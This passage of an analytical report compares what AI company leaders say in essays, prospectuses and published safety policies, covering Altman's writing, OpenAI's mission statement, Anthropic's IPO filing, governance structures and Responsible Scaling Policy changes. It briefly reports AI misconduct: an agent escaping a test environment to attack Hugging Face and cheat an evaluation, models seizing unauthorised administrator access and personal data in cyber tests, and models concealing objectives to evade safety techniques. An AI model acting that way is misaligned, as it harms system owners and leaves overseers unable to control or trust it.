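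Mowshowitz also disliked the tone. Altman had reassured readers that people can adapt to almost anything, and that in the 2030s they will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replied that people did those things three thousand years ago, so Altman was only predicting that people will still be alive. He added that no one can adapt to something that kills them. Altman ended by hoping that humanity would "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence", which Mowshowitz took as telling people not to worry and governments not to regulate.

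Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, made the narrower objection that the social media example suggests developers can already give an AI system a goal and have merely chosen a short-term one. He was more worried that nobody would be able to align a superintelligence with any goal.

Daniel Faggella, a more forgiving critic, expected the singularity to be violent but did not blame Altman for calling it gentle, because "the incentives make it hard to say otherwise". This is plausible but overstated. Amodei also runs a company that depends on investors, customers and recruits, yet he was warning about mass unemployment at around the same time. Incentives may discourage frankness, but they did not stop the two men from saying very different things about jobs.

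There is also a reasonable case for the essay, because Altman published dated predictions about his own industry that readers can hold him to. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, called Altman's and Amodei's predictions "very bold, very testable". Altman also put alignment ahead of wide distribution, though he gave no method. If OpenAI ever released a superintelligence it had not aligned, employees and journalists could quote the essay against the company.

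The journalist Matt Yglesias wanted to know which new policies Altman thought a richer world should consider. Mowshowitz defended Altman's lack of policy detail, arguing that any answer would involve trade-offs between things people hold sacred, and that anyone who names such a trade-off before it becomes unavoidable will be attacked for it. One of his readers sympathised but felt that Altman was pretending the trade-offs didn't exist.

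OpenAI later became more specific about social policy. According to BestHub's *Sam Altman Says Superintelligence Is Near*, OpenAI's April 2026 policy blueprint proposed treating basic access to AI as a right, and expanding unemployment benefits, Medicaid and social security for workers whom AI permanently replaces. Avoiding offence is a better defence for having been vague about social policy than about alignment, since proposing a safety test or a budget for safety research would have offended few people.

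### The word "safely"

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its nonprofit tax return. Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier return had contained the word.

OpenAI did remove "safely" from its mission statement. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, the mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". But Fortune was wrong about the earlier returns. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording for every year since 2016 and found that OpenAI added "safely" only in 2022.

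| Tax year | What the mission statement said about safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" | Included |
| 2021 | OpenAI will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Included |
| 2022–2023 | As in 2021, and its AI "safely benefits humanity" | Included |
| 2024 | Nothing | Removed |

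The news reports therefore exaggerated the history of one word and understated how much the mission statement changed. OpenAI removed every reference to safety and a statement about money that had been there from the start. Willison notes that the mission statement has legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its purpose.

The change may be innocent, with OpenAI simply replacing an old paragraph with its usual slogan. The new sentence closely follows its 2018 charter, and elsewhere in the same filing OpenAI still describes building AI "that safely benefits humanity". Ebrahim points out that the change came as OpenAI was becoming a more profit-focused business. That could easily explain why it dropped the phrase about financial return, but it is weaker evidence about safety.

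### Other companies' versions of superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with two partners. On the company's website, they write that they have only one product, a safe superintelligence, and that their business model means safety is "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The second claim is partly credible, because a company that sells nothing has no customers to satisfy and no launch dates to meet.

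Investors still expect a return. Hetzner (2024) observed at the launch that the founders had not made clear how the company would cover its costs or reward investors. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup* that by February 2025 the company was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion. Investors who pay that much for a company with no product are betting that it will reach superintelligence, preferably before its rivals. The founders plan to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but they don't explain how they would measure whether it is ahead.

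Microsoft's version is "humanist superintelligence", which it plans to build for particular fields such as medicine, with only limited autonomy. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, was franker than Altman about the central problem in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wrote that nobody he had met had "a reassuring answer" to how people could contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter. He also acknowledged "immense competitive pressure" and the possibility that less safe systems would develop faster. Yet in the same essay he described humanist superintelligence as AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box".

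*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. The promise would be more credible if Microsoft gave up something valuable, but Suleyman's essay names no capability that the company will forgo, and it ends with an invitation to apply for jobs. *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (Axios, 2025) interpreted the launch as an attempt to catch up with rivals. If that is right, Microsoft had little to lose by announcing that it wouldn't put winning above everything else.

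Mark Zuckerberg has written two statements about "personal superintelligence", by which he means AI that helps each user pursue their own goals. One of them, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* from July 2025, has two sentences on safety. In it, he also predicted that people would spend less time in productivity software and that devices such as glasses, which Meta sells, would become their main computers. The letter came out hours before a quarterly earnings call, according to Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you*.

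Zuckerberg wrote much more in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. The essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). Zuckerberg did not mention the incident. He announced that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is more concrete than anything in Altman's 2025 essay. But Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors, and he did not promise to publish the criteria.

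Zuckerberg also redefined alignment as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". He argued that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal AI agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. This treats popularity as proof of safety, but billions of people also use social media feeds, including Meta's, which Altman considers misaligned. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg was turning AI safety into a question of who has power instead of whether people can control the systems.

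PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", the business that pays for Meta's AI. As in Altman's essay, some of the most precise statements are about water, such as Meta's promise that by 2030 it will restore more water than it uses.

Anthropic has combined the largest promises with some of the gravest warnings. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described how much good AI could do, and Mowshowitz thought it brushed aside the hard questions in the same way as Altman's. Amodei has since warned about mass unemployment and called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Both the promises and the warnings support Anthropic's case for existing, because the benefits are a reason to build powerful AI and the dangers are a reason to want a careful company to build it. Amodei may well believe this, but it is also a good argument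 for buying from Anthropic or working there.

### Altman in 2026

In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. About a week later Altman said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity" and that superintelligence would be "hugely positive", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. By September he called the escape OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. He told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless it could make a credible case that people could control and monitor it.

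On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company must show it has adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold.

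The 2025 plan was to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and available to everyone. By late 2026, Altman no longer thought alignment would be enough. He and Brockman now argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

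They also suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure for the limits. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. A company can make a model more capable without changing this score, for example by giving it tools or more time to reason, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss part of the danger.

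Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI had published its own perplexity scores, and outsiders can at least argue about a named measure. But for now the proposal doesn't require OpenAI to do anything. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked that it sounded like a satirical headline, since Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace.

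Promises about superintelligence also depend on what the word means. In September 2025, Altman told a German newspaper that he would start using it for AI that makes scientific discoveries "humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). A year later, an OpenAI system solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but in November 2026 he still described superintelligence as something in the future. If the definition keeps shifting beyond what AI can do, a promise about building superintelligence may never take effect.

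### "Doom marketing"

Some critics suspect that companies publish optimistic essays to keep the public and regulators calm, while others suspect that they use warnings to sell their products. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they are dangerous.

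These critics got a new example in June 2026, when Anthropic suggested in a blog post that slower AI development might help societies deal with the technology's "immense implications", provided that its peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Anthropic was then valued at $965 billion and had filed confidentially to go public a few days earlier.

The accusation has some merit. A company that warns about the power of its AI is also telling investors and customers that the AI is powerful. Anthropic didn't offer to slow down alone, so it gave up little by publishing the post. And if every company slowed down together, the leaders could more easily stay ahead.

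The same facts also fit an honest warning, since a sincere company that feared its rivals would attach the same condition. An actual slowdown could hurt a company whose share price depends on growth. If Anthropic only wanted to excite investors before selling shares, it could have chosen a safer subject than the case for slower development. The timing proves little, since its prospectus would have to discuss risks anyway.

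Other companies have faced the accusation too. Some people called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt, although OpenAI's system had escaped from its test environment. Altman had called Anthropic's Mythos announcement "fear-based marketing", but by November he was issuing warnings that critics could describe the same way.

Zuckerberg questioned the companies' consistency instead of their motives. He wrote that he did not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". The usual answer is that somebody will build it anyway, so it is better for careful people to get there first, but a company that only wanted to be first could give the same answer.

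A profit motive can explain both optimism and alarm, so its presence does not show that either is insincere. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or merely marketing itself. If both kinds of company would publish a given warning 60 percent of the time, the warning leaves the reader's estimate that the company is sincere at 50 percent. If a sincere company would still publish it 60 percent of the time but one that was merely marketing itself would do so only 20 percent of the time, perhaps because the warning frightens customers, the estimate rises to 75 percent. Settling the argument would require evidence of how the warning affected sales, investment or regulation, which the text of the warning can't provide.

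### Comparing what leaders say over time and to different audiences

A careful reader can establish from a leader's writing what he promised, what he left out and how his wording changed, but not whether he believed what he wrote or whether his company acts on it. Comparing several texts gives some indirect evidence of belief, especially if he had less to gain from the earlier ones.

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes the race to superintelligence. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he tries not to guess what AI leaders are thinking, but that many of them were writing about these ideas long before they were billionaires running powerful companies. They are therefore unlikely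 to have invented their hopes and fears to sell a product, though the money may since have changed which ones they emphasise.

Leaders' private remarks are another useful comparison. In October 2026 Altman told OpenAI employees about three ways the industry might develop AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Governments could set up an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, the leading AI companies could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop all the others. He preferred the international body and opposed the third option, according to *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). He also said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for everyone to agree.

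These remarks were close to what Altman said in public. Later that month he argued against a single superintelligence in a Cheeky Pint interview (*Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, 2026). In the November post, he and Brockman argued for shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. If his public warnings were only marketing, he might have spoken quite differently in private. But he also wants to keep his employees, and he could reasonably have expected some of them to talk to journalists. The Information published its account of the meeting about a week later.

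## What companies tell investors

A prospectus is the document in which a company describes itself to people who may buy its shares. It must cover the important ways in which investors might lose money, whereas company leaders can leave whatever they like out of an essay. In the United States, the prospectus is the main part of a registration statement, which the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the company's initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public.

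### Why lawyers prefer warnings to promises

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that misstates an important fact or misleads them by leaving one out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $63 and a court blamed the whole fall on an omission, buyers who still held their shares could claim up to $19.6 billion in total.

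A prospectus tends to contain many warnings and much general optimism but few commitments. Lawyers tend to add warnings wherever they can, since an extra one does the company little harm and may protect it. General optimism is fairly safe because courts usually treat it as sales talk. Promises are riskier, because if the company breaks one, investors can argue that it never meant to keep it.

A warning that something "may" happen is weak evidence that the company expects it, and much weaker than an admission that it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing data-security failures as only a possibility after it had found a flaw that exposed users' data. Lawyers therefore have good reason to mention past failures. Anthropic conceded in its filing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented",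 as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

Going public may also make a company more careful about what it publishes elsewhere. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). An injured person's lawyer could quote an essay or a safety policy to show that the company knew about a danger. This gives Anthropic a reason to write less about danger, although it has not stopped writing about it.

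### What Anthropic warned about

Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words over more than 90 pages, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The length alone means little, since Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company with no comparable danger to describe, used 50,400 words. Meta used 15,600.

The most widely quoted warning is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News printed the full sentence, in which this could happen if developers didn't use appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The danger would be greatest if people misused or weaponised the systems, or gave them a lot of autonomy.

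Anthropic was blunter about its existing products, writing that its most capable models have shown abilities that could provide "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

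Some of the warnings concern safety research. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including research on safety, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a further admission that models have become better at evading some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic's ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline as a result".

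Errors could also carry over from one model to the next, because Anthropic uses current models to build later ones. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning that these errors could compound "in ways that may be difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic added that it might not notice a big acceleration in its own development until after it had happened.

Anthropic made this warning more urgent in an amendment dated 2 November, a week after the first filing. It wrote that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the addition and explains that reaching this threshold would trigger extra safety rules. Someone who cares only about safety would want to know this as much as an investor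 would. Securities law gave Anthropic a reason to publish its estimate before it reached the threshold, because the extra rules could affect its business.

Anthropic also told investors about commercial pressure that might make these problems worse. It said that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, but acknowledged that their capabilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. This resembles the theoretical race in which teams cut back on safety even though they all understand the danger.

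Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophe. That would leave only Anthropic's own assets to pay for the worst accidents, so victims might not be fully compensated.

### The price of taking a position on safety

Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. Anthropic also told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue.

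Anthropic told prospective investors that it would continue advocacy that might reduce their profits, which is more informative than a general statement that safety matters. However, Anthropic did not promise to do so, and it may expect the advocacy to benefit it in the long run, for example if a law imposed the cost of safety work on its rivals too.

A reputation for safety can help or hurt sales to business customers. In the twelve months to the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, and about 250 each brought in more than $10 million. Evidence of safety work helps win such customers. On the cover of its filing, Anthropic describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to safety and responsibility. But it also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection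 in their contracts.

### Candid or understated?

Mills called Anthropic's S-1 filing "unusually candid" about building a business on technology that may become harder to control. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

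He pointed out that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The company wrote "Concerns have been raised" about existential risk, without saying whether it shared them. But on the benefits, it wrote "We believe this abundance of AI will rapidly transform every sector" of the economy. The warning also gives no probability, although Nolan reports that Amodei, the company's leader, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

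He complained that, as he read the filing, Anthropic would host outside evaluators whatever its rivals did but would slow frontier development for safety only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also noted that its core business plan was to use AI to speed up the building of better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. An investor could reasonably conclude that the company would not slow down alone. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next major training run, so its prospectus may have understated its willingness to slow down.

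Mills and Mowshowitz are partly answering different questions. Mills compared the filing with other companies' prospectuses, and by that standard it is extraordinary. Mowshowitz compared it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere, and its treatment of extinction is muted next to those statements. Anthropic was still quite direct about weapons, hacking and its own incomplete safeguards.

Legal incentives help explain why Anthropic listed dangers but did not say how much revenue it would give up for safety. It could list another danger at little risk, but a promise to give up revenue might have led to lawsuits if the company later broke it. Its silence is therefore weak evidence that it would give up little. Legal incentives explain the wording about extinction less well, because Anthropic could have written "we believe" there too.

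The companies' public roles were already becoming less distinct before the filing. In September 2026, Altman was calling for caution after the attack on Hugging Face, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Amodei appeared at the keynote of Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference for business customers. The day before, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) cited several sources who expected the offering to go ahead that year despite a surge of public concern about AI safety.

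OpenAI had an accident to explain that month and Anthropic was looking for investors, so it is understandable that OpenAI would sound more cautious and Anthropic more commercial. Securities law also limits how a company can promote itself while it is registering shares, but lets it continue its ordinary communication with customers, so lawyers would have been more comfortable with Amodei describing products than predicting the future. Still, an appearance at a trade conference is weak evidence of a change in priorities.

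### Who can put safety before revenue

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that only one was for sale. The cover of the Anthropic filing states who holds each class and what those holders can vote on.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share |
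| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 percent of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic set it up to help balance profit against the company's public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's Class T, F and E shares carry votes but no right to profits.

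Public investors therefore can't outvote the founders on general matters, and they have no say over the trust's majority on the board. If they dislike a safety decision, their main option is to sell. Selling can still influence the company by lowering the share price, which makes raising money more expensive and the company less attractive to employees who receive shares as pay.

The trust's main power is its right to fill a majority of board seats, but that right does not always give it a majority of votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the trust could fill four of Anthropic's seven seats. One of the four was vacant, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and Amodei could break a tie. Anthropic had not yet published the trust agreement. It did so nineteen days later, as an exhibit to its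 registration statement, which let outsiders check claims they could not verify before.

Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the founders would largely run the company until enough of them had left for the trust to take over. He also thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its choice of directors fits this description. The three whom loops lists are Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. They know how to run large organisations, but none of them became known for work on AI safety.

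If the trust failed to do its job, few outside investors could take it to court. Under the trust agreement, an investor or group can sue only if it has held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power continuously for a year and keeps it until the case ends. The 10 percent calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement separately.

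Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Even if only half of its shares counted towards the calculation, buying 10 percent of them would have cost nearly $90 billion.

Delaware law also lets smaller shareholders with at least $2 million in shares sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. But the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. People outside the company cannot bring this kind of case, even if its models harm them.

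Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report on how it has served its purpose. In Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), president Daniela Amodei promises an annual account with "concrete proof of our progress". Her foreword is mostly about benefits, such as Claude's help with an Ebola outbreak and the discovery of more than 33,000 serious software flaws. Chakravorti complains that such disclosures describe effort instead of results. He wants a second document on how AI harms people who are not shareholders, such as workers who lose skills by relying on it too much.

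These arrangements determine who sits on the board, but a delay usually starts with managers. Sharma reports that Anthropic decides case by case whether to delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use. A board committee helps oversee safety, while the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final judgement on most risk assessments. Sharma's test is whether anyone can insist on a delay when it means missing a revenue target, and he suggests finance chiefs calculate what a 90-day delay would cost.

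A rough version of that exercise is possible for Anthropic, which took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a 90-day delay cost it a fifth of a quarter's revenue, it would lose $3.4 billion. Mowshowitz put its available cash at $131 billion before the offering, so it could easily survive the loss.

The longer-term obligations are much larger. In the November amendment, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Spread evenly over twenty years, that would be about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. As Mills notes, some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Customers, however, can cut their usage fairly quickly. Anthropic can therefore afford one delay but might not be able to afford a long period without growth.

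### OpenAI's foundation and Elon Musk's control of SpaceX

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that made its business a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept about 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. The Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust because it can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group, while the trust chooses only a majority of Anthropic's directors.

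The attorney general of Delaware, who had the power to challenge the deal, obtained further conditions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a model's release. When the directors of OpenAI Group decide on safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, whereas Anthropic's directors must weigh profit too.

OpenAI's structure may be weaker than it looks. At first, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the business, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been checking their own decisions. The Foundation also gets richer when OpenAI's shares rise, while Anthropic's trustees don't gain when Anthropic's shares do. And the nonprofit board's legal power did not help it when it tried to dismiss Altman in 2023.

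SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B shares carry ten votes each and the right to elect a majority of the board, and Elon Musk would hold enough of them to control the outcome of shareholder votes. He could choose to put safety before profit, but investors would have no practical way to make him do so.

The SpaceX filing has about 38 pages of risk factors, for a business that includes rockets and satellites as well as AI. In April, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that SpaceX had warned, in a version of the prospectus, about investigations into sexually abusive images that xAI's product had created. SpaceX said it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations. It also listed the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot, Grok, as a risk, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's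 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

SpaceX warns investors about embarrassing products and the regulators who might punish them. Musk shares Amodei's fear of an AI takeover, but Mills considered Anthropic the first company in modern history to include such extreme existential warnings in a prospectus. If Anthropic had written its warning only because the law required it, SpaceX would probably have written a similar one. Anthropic seems to have had some choice about how prominent to make the warning, although the difference may also reflect that AI is a larger part of its business.

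### What investors have asked for

The clearest evidence of investor pressure is in contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Broadcom, a chip company, is financing Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes, with unpaid interest accruing at 9 percent a year. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, it would owe almost $3.8 billion in interest after one year.

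These terms reward Anthropic for growing quickly, and a safety delay that reduced revenue could mean it receives less money from Google. This is an inference, since Google might waive a target or Anthropic might still meet it. Some terms also limit what investors can do. The same exhibits cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent, and most of Anthropic's strategic partners hold non-voting shares.

Analysts disagreed about whether Anthropic's unusual structure was a problem. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duty to balance profit against a public purpose could lead some investors to value the shares less. PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, gave Anthropic's governance 8.0 in a scorecard written before the filing, and considered it structurally simpler than OpenAI's. The score could have changed to anything between 5.5 and 8.5, because PitchBook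 didn't yet know whether the founders would have control or whether the trust would keep its status. Its analysts were more concerned about uncertainty than about the money Anthropic might spend on safety.

Some investors have asked for more disclosure. After SpaceX listed in June, SOC Investment Group, a shareholder organisation, complained to the SEC that the prospectus omitted the departure of xAI's co-founders after the takeover. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes the complaint, which was about whether investors could make an informed decision. SOC was not asking for safer AI, though the departure of senior researchers can matter to both.

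Shareholders at older technology companies have voted on proposals about AI. At Apple's annual meeting in 2024, more than a third of the votes supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and the ethical rules it followed. A few months earlier, about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on misinformation made with AI. Both proposals failed, but the votes show that a sizeable minority of investors wanted more information. These investors were asking for reports, which cost a company far less than delaying a product.

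Anthropic's warnings did not deter investors from buying its shares. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The company sold 980 million at $83, raising $81.3 billion. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

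Investors could have bought Anthropic's shares even if they fully believed the prospectus's warning about human extinction. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. If that happened, nobody would be left to spend the returns from any investment, so the danger doesn't make Anthropic's shares a worse choice than another company's. As Direct Message News put it, "Nobody can buy out of the downside". A lost contract or a lawsuit, however, would hurt Anthropic in particular. The extinction warning may therefore have deterred investors less than the warnings about customers and computing bills.

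Anthropic would survive a smaller catastrophe and face lawsuits and new laws, so its investors have a financial reason to want protection from one. This is where their interests come closest to the public's, although they would still weigh the cost of prevention against Anthropic's losses rather than everyone's.

The later trading doesn't clearly show what investors want either. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45 percent above it, according to another Fortune article, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Anthropic had announced its training delay four days earlier. If investors had wanted growth above all else, one might have expected them to sell, but there was no lasting fall. They may have thought the delay was too short to matter,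 though, or have been reacting to other news about the company.

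## How published safety policies have been changed

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It keeps the old versions online, so anyone can compare its promises over time. The biggest change was to its promise to pause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Models at higher levels needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level. It expected the requirements for level 3 to be "difficult, binding constraints".

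Anthropic added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, describes one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

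In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause training "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally. Anthropic was slightly more guarded when it announced the policy, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

The second version, in October 2024, kept the promise but widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would have to press the US government for regulation. An ordinary competitor could now trigger the exception, which had previously required an actor that was malicious or close to it.

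In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The exception to this commitment was in a footnote, so readers could easily miss it.

### Smaller changes before 2026

In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the exact requirements in the first version of its safety policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, and the second version extended the time allowed between rounds from three months to six. It also had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin it had promised, and the second version dropped the numerical margin.

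In both cases Anthropic missed a requirement and then relaxed it. It argued that the short deadline produced rushed tests and that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. Both arguments are reasonable. Outsiders know about the failures because Anthropic disclosed them.

Anthropic was less open about a change in March 2025, when it dropped its promise to define its tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model. It explained in the changelog at the end of the policy that dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels, but the summary on its website did not mention that it had dropped anything.

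Two months later Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time. That same month it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required it to protect its models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. Even if that is correct, the change made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic needed to meet it.

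### What version 3.0 removed and added

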